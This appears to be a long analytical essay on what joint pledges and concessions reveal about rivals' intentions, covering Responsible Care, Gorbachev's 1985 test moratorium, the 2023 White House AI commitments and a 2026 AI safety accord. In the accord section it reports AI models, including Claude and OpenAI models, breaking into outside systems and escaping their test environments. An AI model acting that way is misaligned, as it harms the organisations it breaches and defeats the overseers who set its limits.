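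The improvement was in the effect of accidents at member companies. Before the programme, an accident at a member hurt other companies by about 0.8 of a percentage point more than an accident at a non-member, but this difference disappeared afterwards. Members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other firms. Each member was containing the damage its own accidents did to competitors, including those that had not joined.

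The members were paying for something that benefited their rivals, but that doesn't necessarily mean enmity among them was low. A company could agree to contain its own accidents because the others were containing theirs, even if it disliked them. Joining could also bring private benefits that the study didn't measure, such as easier relations with a town council or a better defence in court. Barnett and King leave open why companies joined when non-members enjoyed the same protection. They mention large firms' power over their suppliers as one possible reason, but note that the evidence for it is anecdotal.

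### Who joined, and what they did afterwards

Membership would have been evidence of a company's friendliness if friendlier companies had been more likely to join. King and Lenox could not measure friendliness, but they found that members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which gave them more to lose from the industry's bad name. Members also polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same business. We would expect this if companies joined to shield themselves from criticism.

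King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their emissions, to test whether members then cleaned up faster. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

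Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference for a company was 0.045 points a year on this scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation of annual changes. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, so they were more confident that the programme had no benefit than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the acceleration after 1989 was mostly among non-members, whose annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

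Another possible explanation for the result is that members reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. But a later study, which covered a longer period and used a different method, reached a harsher conclusion. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution from all plants was falling by 4% a year.

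The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

So members seem to have become safer without becoming cleaner. An explosion makes the news and lowers share prices across the industry, while a slow leak into a river usually does neither. This pattern fits better if members were protecting a shared reputation and their own plants than if they were acting out of goodwill towards one another or the public. This is an inference from two separate studies, and neither measured motives.

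In 2002, the association's defenders responded to the pollution findings by pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now faced a mandatory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Outside certification of the whole programme became mandatory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants before and after that change and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Certification could still have given outsiders a better reason to believe members' reports.

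### Restraint under threat of a law

Legislators were watching the industry too. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the prospect of a law can produce voluntary restraint. Citizens who want a law have to organise, which takes time and money. Companies can make organising not worth the effort by giving citizens part of what they want in advance.

Suppose a law would force an industry to cut pollution by 10 units, each worth 1 to the public, and campaigning for the law would cost the public 4. If the industry does nothing, the public gains 6 by campaigning. If the industry voluntarily cuts 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, which equals the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to campaign. The industry has then avoided 4 units of cuts. If campaigning costs only 1, the industry has to cut 9 units to prevent a campaign. Voluntary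 cuts therefore increase as the threat of a law grows, and in this example they don't depend on how companies feel about their competitors.

Maxwell and his co-authors tested this with data on toxic chemical releases across US states, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more where the threat was greater. Membership is an imperfect measure, because plant managers in a state with many conservationists may be conservationists themselves. According to the Duke Chronicle, Lenox also thought the industry's long-run improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

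These studies show that chemical companies had reasons to cooperate however hostile they were to each other. None of them shows that the hostility was high. To test that, a researcher would need to know how much each company minded its competitors' success, for instance by checking whether companies were slower to help a direct competitor than a firm that made something else. An observer in 1989 who concluded from Responsible Care that the companies had become friendlier was reading too much into it.

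### A halt that Washington called propaganda

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become the Soviet leader in March, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January. He offered to extend the halt if the United States stopped too. The United States declined and went on testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times. Soviet tests did not resume until February 1987.

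American officials had reasons for suspicion. In the spring Gorbachev had offered to freeze medium-range missiles in Europe at current levels, which gave the Soviet Union ten times as many as the West, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russian Easter Overture*. President Reagan argued that a test ban would also favour Moscow. The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985) reported his argument that the United States needed to carry out tests the Soviets had already done. Papers Past's *Reagan not ready yet* records his claim that Moscow was ahead in modernising its weapons. If so, a five-month pause would have done little to hold back the Soviet programme.

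The halt was also plainly meant for a large audience. Besides choosing the anniversary, Moscow made the announcement just before a meeting of foreign ministers in Helsinki, and Time's *Disarming Tiff* described the result as an "unexpected public relations advantage". A Japanese-language Soviet radio broadcast to Japan, listed in the contents of a US government translation service, JPRS (1985), attacked the American response as the "legalization" of explosions. Members of the US House of Representatives were trying to pass a resolution on nuclear testing before Reagan met Gorbachev that autumn. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* (1985) accused the resolution's supporters of undermining the president.

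A year later the official view had hardened. Gorbachev announced another extension on television on 18 August 1986. Two days later, a US government media analysis (Reagan Library, 1986) judged that he was speaking mainly to West European and American critics of Reagan. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, agreed. In *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, he called the halt a centrepiece of the Soviet "propaganda offensive". He thought that Gorbachev had taken a risk by proposing it, had seen it winning support in Congress and among US allies, and had decided to increase the pressure instead of backing down.

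Officials were probably right that Western publics were an audience, but they were not the only one. A December 1985 White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985) acknowledges that Moscow was pressing for a joint halt to testing through confidential diplomatic channels as well as in public. Gorbachev also sent Reagan a personal offer to open Soviet test sites to inspection if the United States joined the moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* observed that this made the offer harder to dismiss as a ploy. A private letter is as easy to produce as a speech, so it doesn't prove sincerity, but it does suggest that Gorbachev wanted a reply from Reagan as well as approval from Reagan's critics.

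The United States was also trying to win over the public. On the day of the Soviet announcement, the White House invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test, in a statement that referred to going "the extra mile" (Reagan Library, 1985). *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (Matlock, 1985) shows that officials were already preparing the invitation on 18 July, so it was not the hurried counter-move it appeared to be. An observer in Moscow who relied on timing alone would have misread it, just as Washington may have misread the Soviet testing halt.

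### What the halt cost, and what the seismometers added

Gorbachev argued that nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without testing them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. By that logic, the halt set back Soviet weapons development more the longer it lasted. If Soviet laboratories had just finished a series of tests, as Reagan believed, they would have lost little in the first five months. By early 1987 they had gone nearly nineteen months without a test while American laboratories kept testing. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes resistance to the halt from the Soviet military in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which suggests that the people it affected considered it a real sacrifice. Outsiders could not see how many Soviet designs were waiting to be tested.

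Even so, an American official should have learned something from the extensions. Suppose the official initially thought there was a one in five chance that Gorbachev had low enmity towards the United States, and judged that a hostile leader would have been half as likely as one with low enmity to keep the halt going for so long. That likelihood ratio of 2 should have raised the official's estimate to one in three. The official would still think hostility more likely, but would have a better reason to test Gorbachev with a counter-offer.

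Outsiders also helped verify the halt. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and American scientists arrived with the equipment that July. The instruments could detect much smaller explosions than distant stations could, which made cheating harder.

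They provided evidence on whether a secretive state would let foreigners with scientific instruments work near a military site, which many in Washington had doubted. They did not make the halt a greater burden for a government that intended to keep it. Matlock mentioned "the instrumentation installed by the private group" in his note of August 1986 but saw nothing new on verification in Gorbachev's speech. He had a point, because Moscow had made this arrangement with a private group that opposed testing and not with the US government. Still, a government that wanted only public approval could have won it without admitting any foreigners.

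### Concessions that changed more minds

Matlock's note also listed the steps that would have persuaded him. He wrote that Gorbachev should start reducing nuclear weapons if he wanted to eliminate them, and end the war in Afghanistan if he wanted peace. If Gorbachev was serious about verification, he should accept American proposals to improve it and work with Washington to bring into force two unratified 1970s treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. Matlock offered these as talking points against Moscow, but the Soviet government took all of these steps within a few years.

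| Matlock's demand, August 1986 | What Moscow did |
|---|---|
| Start reducing nuclear weapons | Signed a treaty in December 1987 to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| Improve verification and ratify the testing treaties | Measured explosions jointly with the United States at both countries' test sites in 1988, and ratified the treaties in 1990 |
| Stop the war in Afghanistan | Withdrew its last troops in February 1989 |

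The missile treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and it allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Then, on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units.

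In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why such concessions can succeed where smaller gestures fail. He distinguishes trustworthy states, which prefer to return cooperation, from untrustworthy ones, which prefer to exploit it. An untrustworthy state may make a small concession to be trusted on something larger. A convincing concession must therefore be large enough that a state planning to cheat later wouldn't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would still risk it.

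In an invented example, two states have ten disputes of equal size. One state concedes some of them, and if this convinces the other state of its goodwill, the other state will cooperate on the rest. A hostile state loses 1 on each dispute it concedes and gains 1 by cheating on each of the others, so it can profit from feigning goodwill as long as it concedes fewer than five. A state with low enmity minds the other's gains less, so it loses only 0.5 on each concession, and it gains 1 from honest cooperation on each remaining dispute. If it concedes six, it loses 3 and gains 4, while a hostile state would lose 6 and gain 4. Six concessions are therefore enough to tell the two apart.

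If foreign publics reward the conceding state with 2, whatever its motives, a hostile state that concedes six disputes now breaks even. A rival therefore needs to see a seventh concession to rule out hostility. The low-enmity state still comes out ahead after seven, since it loses 3.5 and gains 5. The more the public rewards a concession, the bigger it has to be to convince a rival.

The test halt was more like conceding one or two disputes. The Soviet Union kept all its weapons and could resume testing whenever it liked, as it eventually did. The cuts of 1988 were larger and harder to reverse, and they would have been a greater sacrifice for an aggressive state than for a defensive one. They included river-crossing units in East Germany, which are much more useful to an army that plans to invade Western Europe than to one that doesn't. Gorbachev announced the cuts from perhaps the most public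 platform in the world, but they were still informative.

Kydd gives most weight to the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts and the Soviet decision to let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. Opinion in Washington changed gradually. Reagan said in Moscow in the spring of 1988 that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. His successor, George H. W. Bush, nevertheless began his term in 1989 with a long policy review because some of his advisers still expected a trick.

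In *A Failed Empire* (2007), the historian Vladislav Zubok weighs the evidence differently, attributing much of what happened to Gorbachev's personality, including his optimism, faith in his own ideas and deep reluctance to use force. On this view, the concessions reflected Gorbachev's unusual character more than a careful effort to reassure a rival, and another Soviet leader might well not have made them. They would still be good evidence of Gorbachev's aims, and perhaps better evidence because they were not calculated. But they would be weaker evidence about the Soviet state, and the American government had reason to care about that because it had to plan for his possible removal.

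A related objection is that the Soviet economy was struggling and cutting the army saved money, so a hostile leader with the same budget might have made some of the same cuts. This weakens the evidence from the size of the army more than the evidence from which units Gorbachev chose to withdraw.

### Cost, timing and persistence

In both cases, the total sacrifice was a worse guide to intentions than the extra sacrifice a hostile actor would have had to make. Chemical companies spent a great deal on plant tours, meetings and advertising for Responsible Care, but a company that wished its competitors ill would have spent the same and received the same benefits.

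Timing is better evidence of who might have been listening than of what the sender wanted. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care when its public standing was collapsing, and Gorbachev began the test moratorium on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. The timing in each case suggests a public audience but doesn't rule out others. Timing is better evidence of motive when the sender acts after the outside reward has gone. If chemical companies had worked harder to protect their competitors once the public had stopped worrying, goodwill would have been a better explanation.

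Persistence is easy to overrate for the same reason. Responsible Care has lasted for decades, but for its first decade or so members set their own targets and graded themselves, so staying in required little. The test halt lasted less than two years, but with each extension the Soviet Union gave up more tests while the United States gave up none. The extensions were still only moderate evidence, because Western applause also continued. When the halt ended in February 1987, an American sceptic could have concluded that it had been just for show. But two days later Gorbachev dropped his demand that any agreement on medium-range missiles wait for limits on American missile defences, which opened the way to the treaty he signed in December.

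## Pledges signed at the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies have twice made joint safety pledges that resemble Responsible Care, because competitors promised the same things at the same time. The US government brokered both pledges, so it helped write the promises that it then rewarded as an outside audience.

### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to:

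- test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks
- share information with one another and with governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance with watermarks
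- publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

The promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4. Most of the companies that joined in September did not build models that powerful, so they gave up little by signing. Some of the first seven companies promised to continue what they already did. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it that March.

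The promise to share information was the one that most directly helped rivals. A lab that learns how users got around another lab's safeguards can fix the same weakness in its own model. The companies also promised to create or join a forum for common safety standards, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. But the signatories had agreed only to "work toward" sharing information, and each could decide what to share. None had to slow down or lose a customer, so even a lab with high enmity toward its rivals could have agreed to these terms without giving up much.

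The government gained more, because the pledge gave the White House something to show while Congress was far from passing an AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had published a plan for AI legislation in June, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to obtain licences. The White House said in its July announcement that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues.

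This timing gave each company a reason to sign, regardless of what it thought of the others. Voluntary restraint can make a strict law seem less necessary, as in the model by Maxwell and his co-authors, and officials drafting an order were likely to start from what companies had already accepted. Refusing would have been legal, but it would have drawn attention to a company just as officials were deciding how strict to be. Biden's order, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

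### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. Scores varied widely, with an average of a little over half of the available points and a high of 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

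Because the scores depend on disclosure, a company may score zero either because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and a strong interest of their own in protecting models that were very expensive to train. The low average score for weights therefore probably understates how much the companies were doing, but outsiders had no way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments in a form that others can verify.

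Companies that had signed the same text later behaved differently, at least in what they disclosed. Compliance can therefore reveal something that a signature does not, although it may not reveal hostility toward rivals. OpenAI's first place among the sixteen companies is weak evidence that it was the least hostile, because a famous company with a large policy staff will publish more about itself than a maker of business software, and customers and officials value most of what it publishes.

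An overall score can also hide how much a lab shares with its rivals. Suppose the eight commitments have equal weight, and one lab scores 90% on seven of them but zero on sharing information with competitors. Its overall score is about 79%. Another lab that scores 60% on all eight ends up 19 points lower, even though it shared more with its rivals. An observer interested in enmity between labs should look at information sharing separately, and should check whether a lab still shared its findings when secrecy would have given it a commercial advantage.

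### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that five of the executives signed for AI developers: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth was Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. All of their companies except xAI had signed the commitments in 2023; Musk launched xAI only in July of that year.

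The accord's terms fit on one page. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | A team within the company | Make sure the controls work and problems get fixed |
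| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure problems get fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Open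 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reported that Washington was considering making the agreement binding.

Talk of a law gives companies another reason to sign, which can appeal to those hostile to their rivals as much as to friendly ones. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can benefit from a burden on its whole industry if the burden falls harder on its competitors. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% for a company with $200 million. A large lab might therefore want to make the accord binding to weaken smaller labs. It might also want a law because it is willing to be careful and needs to know that others will be too.

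The four layers contain no limit on how fast companies may advance, but this doesn't show that the companies opposed one. Amodei had been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Trump, who hosted the signing and was also a signatory, had publicly attacked the idea of slowing AI development two weeks earlier and was unlikely to sign a pledge that limited its speed.

### What signing gave, and what refusing would have cost

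The accord gave rivals very little. According to webindia123, the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so each was making a promise about itself. They wrote that the four layers would give confidence to "each company, its customers, and the public", a list that leaves out competitors. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so competitors would learn the results only if the company shared them or somebody leaked them. Only the regular meetings require the companies to deal with one another.

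The accord gave the government an answer to a series of embarrassing accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. Trump could make that claim only if the companies signed together.

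Refusing to sign would have been especially risky for Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department had restricted access to two of its models, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". The company was also preparing to go public, and a leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A new quarrel with the White House would have given investors reason to worry.

OpenAI had its own reasons to sign, and its absence would have been hard to explain. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote at its developer conference that day, so OpenAI sent its president, Brockman, to sign.

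But signing required little. OpenAI's board, for example, had set up an independent safety committee in September 2024, so the fourth layer largely described something it already had. The high-enmity lab in the earlier example would have lost 5 by helping its rival. Here the help was so slight that such a lab would probably have lost close to nothing extra by signing, and even a modest reward from the government would have made up for it.

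### Six signatures out of six

When every leading company signs a pledge, a signature reveals little about any one of them. This is the pooling case, and the list of signatories supports that reading. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, with Altman and Brockman among the defendants, and two years later he and Brockman signed the same pledge. The lawsuit does not prove enmity, but if Musk did mind OpenAI's success a great deal, that did not stop him from signing.

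The signatories also disagreed about the main issue. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as declaring the job done. A company could have signed because it hoped for much stricter rules or because it hoped to avoid them.

If every company signs a pledge, that is some evidence that signing was easy. Suppose each of six companies is equally likely to have low or high enmity, and every low-enmity company signs. If high-enmity companies sign half the time, each company has a 75% chance of signing, and the chance that all six sign is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. If the pledge is less demanding and high-enmity companies sign 90% of the time, each company has a 95% chance of signing, and the chance that all six sign is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Six signatures are therefore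 about four times as likely under the less demanding pledge.

This calculation assumes that the companies decided independently, and they almost certainly did not. Each could expect the others to attend, and the White House had good reason to choose terms that everyone would accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious programme", in which the least enthusiastic party sets the limits of an agreement that needs everyone's consent. A broker who wants every company to sign will drop any term that would have separated hostile companies from friendly ones. Readers can then infer something about the most reluctant company from the text, but not which company it was.

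Nvidia's signature is even weaker evidence of goodwill between labs, because Nvidia mainly sells chips to companies that build AI and can profit whichever of them wins. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026. This doesn't show that either company refused, since they may not have had a real chance to sign.

A lab would give observers more evidence of its intended audience if it added to the shared text a promise of its own that required a sacrifice, particularly one that helped its competitors and that the White House had not asked for.

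### Compliance with the 2026 accord

There is little public evidence on compliance. In early December 2026 the accord was less than ten weeks old and had nothing comparable to the scores for the 2023 commitments. By 4 October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its creation shows that the administration was still interested in the subject, but not that any company had appointed an auditor.

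The wording will make compliance hard to judge. Internal teams and outside auditors are to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Responsible Care had a similar weakness, although outside auditors are an improvement on its self-graded reports.

A useful study of the accord would compare what each company did before and after 29 September. A board committee created in October would count as a change, but the one OpenAI already had should not. The study would also need to establish who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see and whether the company fixed the problems the auditor found. Even full compliance would be little evidence about enmity, because three of the layers operate entirely inside the company and the outside auditor reports to its board.

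### What common rules could still do for rivals

Rivals may not need to know why a company signed a pledge if common rules and outside audits let them see what it does. In the example of the regulator's fine, a lab could rely on a promise because the regulator enforced it. Audits could have a similar effect without a fine, because each lab could respond to what it learned about the others.

Suppose two labs have 12 months left in their race, and both maintain controls that slow them down. If one secretly drops its controls, it gains 1 for every month the other doesn't know. Once the other finds out, it drops its controls too, and the first lab is then worse off by 2 a month than if both had kept theirs.

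| When the rival finds out | Gain before | Loss after | Net result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 3 | 18 | −15 |
| After 8 months | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| After 9 months | 9 | 6 | +3 |

A more hostile lab might gain 2 a month from pulling ahead. If its rival found out after 3 months, the hostile lab would still gain only 6 and lose 18. Quick, reliable reports could therefore keep both labs careful even if they are very hostile to each other and both know it.

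The protection weakens towards the end of a race. With 4 months left and the same 3-month delay, the less hostile lab gains 3 by cheating and loses only 2. A lab that believes it is about to win has less to fear from exposure, and a rival that expects this may stop trusting the audits before that point.

Audits can work this way only if competitors see the results. Under the 2026 accord, the results go to the company's own board, but the companies could agree at their regular meetings to exchange summaries. The 2023 commitments were stronger on this point because they included a promise to share information about risks across the industry.

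Auditors also have to be willing to report bad news. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Some plants in the experiment instead had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Under the accord, a company has to "partner with" an independent auditor, which appears to let the company choose its auditor, as in the system that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors also have a harder job, because no instrument measures a model's alignment as simply as a meter measures pollution.

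What the auditors disclose also matters, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about one another's capabilities can take more risks. In the earlier example of two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 75% when nobody knew anyone's capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set a safety level equal to its lead, which averages one-sixth, without falling behind. The chance of disaster then rises to about 83%, because teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut precautions.

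Under the accord, companies must monitor both their models' capabilities and their alignment. Sharing the capability results could make rivals more anxious, while a report that a lab's safeguards had passed a demanding test could reassure them. An audit summary meant to calm a race should therefore describe a lab's precautions in detail and reveal as little as possible about how far ahead it is. That may be difficult, since the precautions a lab needs depend on how powerful its models are.

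Even excellent audits would cover only the companies that signed. Chinese developers remained outside the arrangement because Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An American lab that trusted all five other signatories could still hurry because of a competitor whose safeguards it could not check.

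## Safety practices as a message to recruits

A lab can use one audience to put pressure on another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes doing this with job candidates. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice (X), and that he asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he reports, other companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates have told them this.

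### From recruit to rival

Amodei describes a process that starts when Anthropic adopts a safety practice and a researcher with several offers chooses Anthropic because of it. The labs that lost the researcher hear why and copy the practice so they don't lose the next one. Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He calls the process a "race to the top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

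Competition for recruits can lead a rival to copy a safety practice even if the rival minds Anthropic's success as much as before, and it may work better if the rival minds a great deal. Suppose copying a practice would lower a rival's payoff by 8 but let it keep five researchers who would otherwise go to Anthropic. Losing each researcher would lower its payoff by 1, plus a further e because Anthropic would become stronger, where e is the rival's enmity toward Anthropic. Keeping all five is therefore worth 5(1 + e). That is 6.25 for a rival with an enmity of 0.25, which would not copy the practice, and 10 for a rival with an enmity of 1, which would. If copying lowered the payoff by only 4, both would copy it.

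When a lab imitates a rival because it is losing staff, the imitation is therefore either no evidence about enmity or evidence that enmity is high. It does show that the labs are competing for the same people, but they would do so even without enmity, because each needs good researchers for its own work. The pressure to imitate would also fade if labs needed fewer researchers.

Amodei's request is slightly more informative about Anthropic. A company that only wanted to win staff would keep quiet about what attracted them, because a practice stops being an advantage once everyone has it. But Anthropic gives up almost nothing by making the request, and a hostile lab would also like its competitors to adopt practices that slow them down. Amodei sees a tension in the strategy. He thinks it works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

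Rivals may also overestimate how much a safety practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates have to show they fit Anthropic's culture, so they have a reason to cite the practice whatever drew them there. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But a lab that wants to stop losing candidates only needs to convince them that it has the practice, so it is likely to copy the visible parts first.

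### Why researchers choose a lab

Amodei does not name a practice, a candidate or a company that changed course, so outsiders have to test each link in the chain separately. Some of the best-known figures on the first link come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. SignalFire estimated in its 2025 report on tech talent that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. It also found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's.

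These figures don't show why people changed jobs. Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted some top engineers, and mentioned Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But Fortune also reported that Anthropic's latest models had beaten OpenAI's and Google's on important software engineering tests, so some engineers may have moved just to work on the best coding model.

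Pay is also hard to separate from principle. When Meta was offering some researchers packages of $100 million in 2025, Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic for these offers than had left other companies, and that some would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2025). Their refusal suggests loyalty to something besides money. But investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that spring and $183 billion in September, so employees who held shares also had a financial reason to stay.

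Eastern Eye, citing Axios, reported that by August 2026 Amodei himself was worried that some new recruits cared more about the financial rewards than about the company's mission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's interviewers had started asking candidates about money, and that some candidates were paying thousands of dollars for private coaching or mock interviews. A coached candidate knows what the interviewer hopes to hear, which makes Mowshowitz's worry more serious.

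Job offers would provide a better test. If a safety practice attracts recruits, the share of candidates who choose Anthropic over a rival should fall after that rival adopts the practice. The labs could calculate this from their hiring records, but outsiders cannot.

### How safety policies spread

Published frontier safety policies are easier for outsiders to track. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* it was the first company to publish such a policy. The policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft.

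Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with encouraging other companies, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Those frameworks did come after the policy, but governments were also pushing in the same direction at the time.

| Date | Policies published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Anthropic's first, then OpenAI's | Britain asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its November summit |
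| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first | Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's second, and the first from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | The Seoul promise fell due at a summit in Paris |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's third | California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | California's law was in force and the EU had a code of practice |

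Pressure from recruits is unlikely to explain why OpenAI became the first lab to imitate Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2023 that it was writing a policy, 37 days after Anthropic published its own. In that time, candidates would have had to read Anthropic's policy, choose Anthropic because of it and tell OpenAI, and OpenAI would have had to respond. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI read the policy itself or was preparing for the British summit. Labs do read one another's policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's, along with guidance from the UK government and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

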